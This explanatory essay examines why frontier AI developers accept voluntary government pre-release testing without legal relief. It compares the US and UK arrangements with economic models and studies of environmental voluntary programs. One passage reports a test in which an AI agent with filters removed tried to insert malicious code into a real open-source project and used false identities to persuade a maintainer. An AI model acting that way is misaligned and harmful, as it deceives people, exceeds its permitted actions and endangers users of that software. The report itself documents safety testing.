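# Why AI developers volunteer for government testing that offers no legal relief

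## What developers agree to, and what they do not get in return

In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom do some of this testing, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. The companies take part voluntarily. No law in either country requires them to submit a model, and the testing bodies have no power to punish a company that refuses.

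A developer that volunteers for testing gives a government access to an unreleased product, often in a version with the safety features removed, and risks an unwelcome finding. To get firms to volunteer for something burdensome, governments can offer legal relief, such as an exemption from a rule, fewer inspections, or protection from lawsuits. Frontier developers get none of these. Their likely reasons for volunteering are fear of regulation, official recognition, reputation, technical information, a better position in court, and sales to governments. Any of these might be enough to make a company sign an agreement but not enough to make it accept testing that could change a release, so the exact terms of the agreements matter.

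### How a test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) focuses its testing on models that are likely to match or surpass the best existing systems. It uses the computing power used to train a model as a rough guide to which models those are. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's procedure and then a pilot. It dates from before February 2025, when the institute changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".

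Developers first give testers access to the model. The testers' version may differ from the one customers will use, because developers often remove some or all of its safeguards, which are the trained refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with, for example, a cyberattack. This lets testers measure what the model can do when nothing blocks it.

Automated tests usually come next. Testers ask the model open-ended questions in a field such as chemistry or biology, and a second AI model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. Human experts also score some answers to check the automatic grader. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a multi-step task. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system, which makes success easy to score.

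The slower testing methods require people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model, either by working through the steps of a fixed scenario or by starting from a loose goal such as making a lot of money. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI arranged its testing in tiers. The light, automated tier takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A worrying or surprising result triggers one to two weeks of partly manual work, and a large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of full red teaming. The institute named tight timelines before a launch as a main difficulty.

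Such tests can produce awkward results for developers. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that UK AISI carried out 122 cyber test runs over four days in July 2026, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created false identities to win over one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. Customers do not use the model under these conditions, but the episode still became public with Anthropic's name on it.

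When testing ends, the testers send their findings to the developer, which may strengthen its safeguards and then decides for itself whether and when to release the system. The developer receives no certificate. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, wrote in a statement of its approach that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", gives no warranty that its feedback is accurate, and bears no responsibility for release decisions.

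### Testers without a regulator's powers

A regulator can typically grant or withhold a license, demand information and impose fines. Neither of the two main testing bodies can do any of these things to an AI developer, so "regulator-led testing" is a loose name for their work.

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, following a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as serving as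 industry's main point of contact in the government, making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task that would be unusual for a regulator.

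CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. It had no permanent director at the time, and two unnamed former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, a developer that deals with CAISI's technical staff is also dealing indirectly with the White House.

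The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff by its own count. The UK government's founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." Critics see this as its weakness. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UK AISI has none of those powers and depends on developers' cooperation. By July 2026 it had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and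 OpenAI.

### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

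Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with their own agreements on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and experts from several agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow for testing in classified settings.

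CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, and NIST did not say how many models were tested before release. NIST wrote of "voluntary product improvements" and did not mention any duty to fix what testers find, any power to delay a launch or any penalty for withdrawing in either announcement. It also did not mention any exemption or immunity for the companies.

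### The executive order of June 2026

A second American channel opened on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It covers only cybersecurity and puts different agencies in charge. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had 60 days to set up the arrangements. NIST, CAISI's parent, only had to be available for consultation.

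Under Section 3(a) of the order, the agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that designation after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets them.

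Under the voluntary terms in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The 30-day period therefore ends when the partners get access, which may be well before any public launch.

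Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause stops officials from using the order as their authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not rule out licensing altogether. Congress could still create such a scheme by statute, and a president can replace the order with another.

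A White House official said the agencies had completed the framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had not published it as of September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could read the order but not the detailed terms for participating developers.

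### The legal relief that is missing

Legal relief comes in several forms, and the American arrangements can be held up against each.

| Form of relief | What a firm would gain | What the American arrangements offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption | Freedom from a rule that binds other firms | None |
| Lighter oversight | Fewer inspections or reports | None; CAISI has no inspection regime to relax |
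| Faster permission | A quicker license or permit | None; there is no federal license for releasing a model |
| Preemption | A federal rule that displaces state laws | None; the order leaves state AI laws alone |
| Safe harbor | A shield from some liability if the firm meets stated conditions | None for model testing |
| Confidentiality | Legal limits on how officials use and share a firm's secrets | Mentioned in the order, without details |

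Developers get no legal relief partly because the federal government imposes few burdens on the release of a model, so it has few to lift. A federal override of state laws would be valuable to them, but Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, noted that the order does not address one, even though the administration had made it a priority only months earlier.

The last two rows need qualification. The order also sets up a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws, and Ropes & Gray thought that a 2015 statute on cybersecurity information might give participants some protection from liability and antitrust claims. That protection would apply only to the information they exchange about flaws, so it would not cover a developer whose tested model later causes harm. On confidentiality, the order makes access "subject to appropriate" protections for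 secrets and intellectual property, but Davis Wright Tremaine listed what those protections would be among the open questions. Even generous terms would only reduce a risk that the company takes on by joining, without changing its other legal obligations.

Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. The UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is voluntary and not legally binding. It leaves future procurement decisions open, so signing it gave OpenAI no claim to government contracts.

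In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster mentioned a say in who the trusted partners are and credibility with national security agencies as practical advantages of taking part. Those may be worth having, but they do not change a company's legal position.

### Pledges, agreements and programs

Governments asked firms to volunteer long before AI, especially in pollution control, and much of the evidence on why firms agree comes from that field. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2000) and the research collection *Environmental Voluntary Approaches* both divide these schemes into unilateral commitments, negotiated agreements and public voluntary programs, which differ mainly in who writes the terms.

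A firm makes a unilateral commitment, or pledge, on its own. The closest recent case in AI is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of September 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is not fully unilateral, since the companies signed together and after a meeting with the president. It is also easy to confuse with the testing agreements, though the signatories differ. Meta and Nvidia signed the pledge but appear in neither of NIST's announcements about testing, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the pledge.

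Each of the five developers has negotiated an agreement with CAISI, and either side can reopen the terms, as CAISI did before May 2026.

In a public voluntary program, an agency writes one set of conditions and firms apply to join. One example was Performance Track, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran for facilities with good environmental records. The framework under the June 2026 order resembles such a program because a single threshold applies to every developer. However, the order told the agencies to design the framework with the companies, and it provides for no formal membership.

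The distinction affects how far the older evidence applies to AI developers. Public programs can have hundreds of members, enough for researchers to compare them statistically with firms that stayed out, while CAISI had announced agreements with five companies by May 2026. A factory that applied to the EPA also had to accept, more or less as the agency set them, the terms for what it would spend, disclose or delay to take part. A frontier developer can negotiate those terms, and may reduce them until it gives up little by signing.

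## Fear of regulation: the theory and the record of pollution programs

A firm may take on a burden voluntarily because it expects that refusing would bring a heavier one, such as a binding rule or another official measure. Economists have modeled how such regulatory threats work, and much of the data for testing the models comes from pollution programs. Both the models and the data suggest that a threat strong enough to make firms join a program may be too weak to make them do anything expensive.

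### When volunteering pays

Suppose that a mandate would cost a firm an amount M. If the firm does nothing, it thinks the mandate will come with probability p₀, so its expected cost is p₀M. If it volunteers, it pays an entry cost c, in money, disclosure and delay. The probability of a mandate then falls to p₁, and the firm's expected cost is c + p₁M. Volunteering is the cheaper choice when c + p₁M is less than p₀M, or

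c < (p₀ − p₁)M.

The right-hand side is what the firm expects to save by making a mandate less likely. The table sets M at 100 and varies the other numbers, which are invented for illustration.

| Case | p₀ | p₁ | Expected saving | Cost of joining | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate threat, light test | 0.4 | 0.1 | 30 | 25 | Join |
| Weak threat, light test | 0.2 | 0.05 | 15 | 25 | Refuse |
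| Moderate threat, deeper test | 0.4 | 0.1 | 30 | 35 | Refuse |
| Near-certain law, light test | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 25 | Refuse |

The firm refuses even the light test if the threat is halved, or if the threat stays the same but the cost of the test rises to 35. It would accept the deeper test only if doing so lowered the chance of a mandate further, to less than 0.05, which would require lawmakers to notice that the test was deeper. The last row shows that a very likely law gives the firm little reason to volunteer, because the firm expects to bear the mandate anyway.

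The inequality simplifies models that economists built in the 1990s. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998) models deals that firms and regulators make to preempt legislation. Their earlier paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows that with a single firm there is always a deal that benefits both sides, but that the amount of pollution the firm agrees to cut depends on the probability of legislation. The firm in the table refuses because the cost of the test is fixed. If it could negotiate, a weak threat would produce a weak agreement instead of a refusal. The firm in the second row, for example, would turn down a test costing 25 but accept one costing 10. AI developers can negotiate too, so their signatures are weak evidence of how strong a threat they felt.

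A firm must also believe that the government will refrain from regulating if the firm volunteers. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) describes a fairly explicit bargain from 1995, in which German industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below the 1990 level by 2005 and the government signaled that it would not impose an energy tax. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak, 2002) compares cases in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France. It finds that such agreements take effect when regulators can make credible commitments, which is harder where power is fragmented and many groups can influence policy. An American agency cannot promise that Congress or a state legislature will not regulate an industry, which keeps p₁ high and the expected saving low.

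### Free riding

A law usually binds a whole industry, so when one firm makes a law less likely, every firm gains, including those that free ride by contributing nothing. Suppose five firms each face a mandate that would cost them 100, and volunteering costs each firm 25. If all five volunteer, the probability of the mandate falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and each firm accounts for an equal share of the drop. Each firm that volunteers therefore lowers the probability by 6 percentage points, which saves it an expected 6. That is less than the 25 it would spend, so no firm volunteers, although each would have come out 5 ahead if all had. Segerson and Miceli also found that free riding can make an agreement less likely when several firms are involved.

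The problem disappears if lawmakers will hold back only when all five firms sign. A single refusal then restores the full threat, so joining is again worth 30 to each firm. This is easier to arrange among a handful of large companies than among thousands of factories, but it is fragile because a firm that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing.

Some firms may cooperate while others free ride. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled an industry that must meet a common emissions target or face a tax. They found that a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. In the five-firm example, if any three signatures were enough to satisfy lawmakers, three firms could each be decisive and pay 25, while the other two would get the 30 without paying.

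A government can also attach a consequence to each refusal. The consequence must cost a firm more than 19 to change its decision, since the firm pays 25 to join and gains only 6. EPA made this kind of threat when it told chemical makers it would order tests of products that no company volunteered to test. A general warning that Congress might act does not have this effect, because a law would apply to members and non-members alike.

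### When a voluntary deal leaves the public worse off

A firm that reasons this way volunteers only if that lowers its total expected cost. In the first row of the table, it expects to spend 35 if it joins (25 on the test, plus a 10 percent chance of spending 100) and 40 if it does not. If a dollar of voluntary effort protected the public as well as a dollar of mandated effort, any deal a firm accepted would give the public less protection, on average, than the chance of a law would have given without the deal.

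A deal can still be better for the public if voluntary spending achieves more per dollar. In the example, the 25 that the firm spends on the voluntary test would have to do more good than 30 spent under a mandate. Segerson and Miceli suggested that this could happen because voluntary deals give firms more flexibility and have lower administrative costs. They also found that a stronger threat generally leads firms to agree to larger cuts in pollution. If legislation is likely enough, the cuts can reach the best level for society, though this is not guaranteed.

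The public does much worse if lawmakers cannot tell a serious effort from a token one, because firms then have no reason to pay for a more thorough test. Suppose a test costing only 5 also lowered the probability of a mandate from 0.4 to 0.1. The firm would choose it over the test costing 25, and its expected spending would be 15, compared with 40 if it did not volunteer.

These comparisons assume that a law was a real possibility. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, described programs that governments set up because they could not pass a law. In their model, firms first decide whether to install cleaner technology on their own, which may head off a pollution tax. The regulator sees how many have done so and decides whether to propose the tax. Congress may reject it, and the more the industry stands to lose, the more likely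 that is. If the tax fails, the regulator can offer a voluntary program that subsidizes the technology. By then no threat remains, and firms join for the subsidy. Such a program may achieve less than the tax would have, but it does not replace the tax, which had already failed.

Lyon and Maxwell based this account partly on American climate policy. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy. Business groups organized some 1,400 lobbies against it, and the White House withdrew the proposal within months. That October the administration published a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programs. Lyon and Maxwell also interviewed four current and former EPA officials. None mentioned regulatory threats as important in creating voluntary programs, and all said that EPA typically used such programs where it lacked legal authority to act.

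Officials can explain why an agency set up a program, but firms may have joined for other reasons. Lyon and Maxwell cited a case study of Johnson & Johnson, which joined several energy programs mainly for benefits such as technical advice and free software. The broader history fits Lyon and Maxwell's account. Coglianese and Nash (2014) wrote in *Performance Track's Postmortem* that EPA had created more than sixty voluntary programs by the mid-2000s, during decades in which Congress passed almost no new environmental legislation.

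### The 33/50 program and its members

EPA started its first formal program of this kind, called 33/50, in 1991. The agency picked 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead, mercury and cyanides, from the roughly 320 that factories already had to report to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The name came from two national goals, which EPA's *The 33/50 Program* gives as a 33 percent cut in releases and transfers of these chemicals by 1992 and a 50 percent cut by 1995, both measured from 1988. A transfer is a shipment of waste to another site for purposes such as treatment or disposal.

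EPA wrote to the chief executives of companies that released the chemicals, and companies joined by replying with a commitment. They also filed plans for reducing their emissions, with goals they chose themselves. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that more than 82 percent of members named a specific target. No one could enforce these commitments, and EPA did not penalize companies that stayed out, missed their targets or left. It offered members public recognition and technical help. By 1995 EPA had invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294, about 13 percent, had accepted. Those members had produced almost 59 percent of all releases of the 17 chemicals in 1990.

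In *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* (1994), the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason studied more than 7,000 firms, of which 1,100 had joined. They reported that companies were more likely to join if they were large, released large amounts or many kinds of toxic chemicals, or belonged to industries that advertised heavily. Companies with high emissions per dollar of sales were in some circumstances less likely to join, which fits the condition above, because they would have had to spend more to make the cuts.

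The way EPA approached a company seems to have mattered too. It first selected 555 companies with substantial releases and consulted with them extensively. At one point as many as 60 percent of these had joined, compared with less than 15 percent of the roughly 6,000 companies it invited later and contacted much less. A company singled out by an agency may well expect it to notice a refusal. But big polluters were more likely to join in any case, so contact alone cannot explain the gap.

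Fear of a new law probably did not drive the program as a whole. EPA had no mandate from Congress to require the cuts, and according to Lyon and Maxwell, the program grew out of requests from major polluters, who wanted formal recognition after the new database had brought them bad publicity. But Innes and Sam found that companies were more likely to join if their plants were in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, although the effect weakened at high levels of membership. They took this as some support for an earlier model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, in which firms clean up voluntarily so that environmental groups will not lobby for stricter rules. If so, some firms felt the threat much more than others.

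### The dispute over its effect

The 33/50 program looks like a success when judged by total reductions. EPA reported that the country met the 50 percent reduction goal in 1994, a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3 percent among members and 42.9 percent among other reporting companies.

The gap may be a selection effect, a difference between members and non-members that the program did not cause. Companies that already planned to cut their emissions had good reason to join and take credit for the cuts. Two of the chemicals were being phased out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, though they made up less than 15 percent of the 1988 total. Others faced upcoming limits on hazardous air pollutants. EPA also measured progress from 1988, so it counted cuts that companies had made before the program existed. Arora and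 Cason put the fall in emissions between 1988 and 1990 at 16 percent.

Arora and Cason nevertheless thought the program had changed behavior. Before it began, releases of the 17 chemicals were falling more slowly than those of other reported chemicals. Between 1990 and 1991, they fell by 21 percent, while releases of the others fell by 8 percent. Non-members also sped up their cuts in the 17 chemicals. Arora and Cason attributed this to cleaner substitutes spreading beyond the program's members, but an outside cause that affected members and non-members alike could also explain it.

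Later researchers used statistical methods to separate the program's effect from the kind of company that joined. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and found that membership significantly reduced toxic releases. Innes and Sam put that reduction at less than 19 percent. Membership also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they had spent substantial sums. However, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) examined more industries over a longer period and argued that the effect disappears after accounting for the general trend over time. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that the program reduced releases in some industries but not others.

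Innes and Sam then found the largest effect. They followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995 and compared each company's releases with its own earlier level, using a model of which companies joined to correct for self-selection. They estimated that membership cut releases by more than 45 percent of members' 1990 average, and that 70 to 85 percent of this effect came in 1992, the first year they counted. This estimate looks high. In their sample, releases fell between 1991 and 1995 by an average of 50 percent at member companies and 34 percent at the rest. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the 45 percent estimate is weighted by toxicity and starts from 1990. Taken at face value, though, it would mean that without the program members would have cut very little while other companies cut a third.

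Company data are hard to interpret because EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its plants took part. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, therefore looked at 2,034 plants belonging to 197 member companies. Between 1991 and 1995, releases fell by 46.3 percent at the 126 plants that had made commitments of their own and by 42.8 percent at the other 1,908. After allowing for each plant's past emissions and for the factors that made it likely to commit, Vidovic and Khanna found no significant effect. However, their comparison would miss the program's effect if companies responded to EPA by cutting releases at all their plants, because the plants without commitments would have improved too.

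*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) reached the opposite conclusion. (Madhu Khanna, who had also worked with Damon, co-wrote this paper; Neha Khanna is Vidovic's co-author.) Releases fell significantly faster among participants than among non-participants, though the effect looked weaker when the analysis used company-level membership. Estimates of the program's effect therefore range from zero to a cut of nearly half in members' emissions. A modest effect, mostly early and at plants that had made their own commitments, would fit more of these results than either extreme.

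### Whether members got lighter enforcement

The 33/50 program seems at first a close parallel to AI testing, because officially it offered no legal relief. EPA called it "enforcement neutral" and said that members would "receive no relief from normal enforcement attention." Arora and Cason found some support for this in EPA's 1993 fines under one statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act. EPA fined 23 companies, and the eight that were members paid the highest fines.

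Innes and Sam tested the claim on a much larger scale, using records of Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions at 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. By 1995, membership had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by an estimated 37 percent. In a second model, membership reduced the likelihood that a plant had any inspection in a given year by 26 percent. The likelihood of an enforcement action, which could be anything from a notice of violation to a lawsuit, was 44 percent lower. Companies also seem to have joined expecting less scrutiny, since an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points.

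This is better evidence than the 1993 fines, which came from 23 companies with no adjustment for their size or the seriousness of their violations. It does not prove that regulators knowingly rewarded members. Innes and Sam allowed for plants' emissions and past violations, but companies that planned to cut pollution may also have become better at following the rules in ways the data do not capture. State agencies, which did most of the enforcement, may have sent their inspectors where they expected more trouble. A company deciding whether to join would have valued fewer inspections whatever the reason.

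This benefit belongs on the right-hand side of the condition for joining, with the expected saving from a less likely mandate. The 33/50 program may therefore have attracted more members, and more effort, than a program that could offer no such relief, as is the case with CAISI.

### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

Fear of regulation played a more open role in Climate Challenge, an agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electric power industry. Trade associations signed a general memorandum on Earth Day 1994, and utilities then signed individual agreements to reduce, avoid or store greenhouse gas emissions by 2000. Each utility set its own commitment and reported on it every year. The department did not penalize utilities that fell short, and they could leave at any time.

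The department said on its website that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation." It also suggested that cuts might earn credit against future requirements, which would have lowered the cost of a mandate for members. The president of the Edison Electric Institute, the main trade association, said in 1996 that the industry would continue its voluntary programs while opposing mandates. The energy tax had already failed when the utilities signed, so the threat was probably weaker than in early 1993. But the Clinton administration had also considered tradable emission permits, and some utilities had more to fear from their state regulators than others did.

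Delmas and Montes-Sancho used those differences in a study of 132 investor-owned utilities, which together produced 61 percent of the electricity from US utilities. Of these, 62 helped negotiate the program's terms and joined early, at a March 1995 ceremony that Vice President Al Gore attended. Another 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never did. Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to fall into each group, then checked whether those likelihoods were related to carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

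Early joiners had faced more political pressure. Members of Congress from their states voted for environmental measures more often, and the utilities spent more on cases before regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the largest sellers in a state. They had already invested more in air pollution controls than other utilities. Late joiners had faced no more political pressure than utilities that stayed out, and had invested less in pollution controls than either other group.

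Early joiners reduced their emissions significantly more than non-members, but late joiners and members as a whole did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative reduction at 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all members together. The size of the first figure is uncertain, because their example of it, a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, is a reduction of about 70 percent. Even the direction is somewhat uncertain, because utilities in states with greener politics may have faced other pressures to cut emissions, in which case they would have made the cuts without the program.

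Late joiners probably signed up for the program's good reputation. In October 1996 the Energy Department announced that members had pledged cuts equal to almost half of what the United States had promised at the 1992 Earth Summit. A utility that signed after that could expect few people to notice if it did nothing. Staying out had also become more awkward. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a nonprofit group, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Signing removed that criticism, and the utility could decide for itself how much to spend.

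A late signature is therefore a reason to doubt a firm's effort, though with only 21 late joiners the study cannot show that all of them were idle. The date is only a clue, because early joiners faced stronger pressure and closer scrutiny, and a company that signs late under the same conditions might work just as hard. Early joiners also had reason to tolerate members who did little. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that broad membership helped keep the agreement alive, and that it might have collapsed if the committed utilities had left in protest.

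## How official pressure brought AI developers to the table

The events of 2023 to 2026 only partly fit the idea that AI developers agree to testing because they fear regulation. Several agreements followed hints of new rules, but testing continued through 2025, when the federal government was removing rules. Developers made their largest concessions in June 2026, after officials singled out individual companies.

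### From Bletchley to the first American agreements

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments should help test new models before release. The British government was in no hurry to legislate, so companies risked little by delaying. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the UK institute access to their newest models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through a separate process in every country.

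Access then improved without a law. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, and by July 2026 the institute was also getting early access to models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The prospect of regulation was too vague to explain much about when each company gave access. Before winning the July 2024 election, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but two years later Britain still had no such law.

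The US AI Safety Institute announced the first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024, the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. A federal agreement could support the argument that the federal government should handle the matter, though it could not stop the governor from signing the bill. OpenAI had made that argument against the bill, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement by saying that such testing should happen at the national level. Anthropic signed a similar agreement, but it had written that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Future of AI Innovation Act, then before the US Senate, was no threat to either company because it would have given the institute a basis in statute and left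 testing voluntary.

The governor vetoed SB 1047 a month later. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden order that had asked developers to evaluate their models for safety, and his vice president soon told a summit in Paris that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety," as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic could have quit testing then, but they stayed. By June 2026, Anthropic had been working with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fear of a federal mandate cannot have been the companies' only reason. Staying required little of them, some states were passing AI laws of their own, and a company that quit would have attracted attention.

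### The agreements of May 5, 2026

Attitudes in Washington changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Anthropic gave access only to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies. When the company proposed giving access to several dozen more organizations, White House officials refused on security grounds, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

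On May 4 the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an executive order that might include a formal government review of new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a separate plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. A White House official called talk of possible orders "speculation." The next day CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

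The one-day gap that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* pointed out proves very little. Lawyers do not negotiate access to a company's most valuable unreleased product in a day. CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic by then, which must have taken time. The companies had probably settled most of the terms before the newspaper story appeared.

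The companies may have felt pressure earlier, though. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) says that White House officials had told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before. Of those three companies, only Google was a new signatory on May 5. Microsoft and xAI may have heard about the plans in other ways, since the White House's cyber office also met technology companies and trade groups that week. One of Axios' sources said the Pentagon plan was being developed before Mythos came out. The dates of news stories therefore don't reliably show when companies first had reason to worry.

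Testimony from people involved is more useful. Axios, drawing on sources at top AI companies, wrote that the labs saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps." This closely matches the threat explanation, but the sources were anonymous and were talking about cooperation with the White House in general, not the CAISI agreements in particular. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton gave different reasons in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, saying that testing builds trust in AI systems and helps the company learn whether they work as intended. She may have meant this, but her statement does not rule out fear as a motive, because a company would be unlikely to say publicly that it had signed out of fear.

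### Bargaining over the executive order

Developers considerably influenced the order that followed. The White House circulated a draft that gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer could release it to other trusted partners. It invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

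*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the reversal to a call that morning from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. Sacks reportedly told the president that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The draft already disclaimed any licensing requirement, in a clause that the final order kept. Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the draft as well, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

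Musk's company xAI had signed its testing agreement with CAISI only two weeks earlier. A company can consistently accept testing on terms it negotiated while resisting a standing system that a later government might make compulsory. The threat explanation fits OpenAI less well. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters in May that the company had called for some version of CAISI's testing to become a national requirement. Anthropic also wants the government to have a legal power to block unsafe releases. A company that already bears the expense of testing may welcome a law that imposes the same expense on its rivals, so a mandate could also benefit it. The participation condition set out earlier, in which a firm volunteers to make a mandate less likely, does not describe such a company well.

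Trump signed a revised order on June 2. It cut the government's window to 30 days, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials consulted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The shorter window fits Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a weak threat produces a weak agreement instead of a refusal. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought voluntary review had become "the ceiling," the most this administration would attempt. Some of the president's own supporters wanted more. Days before the canceled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing mandatory.

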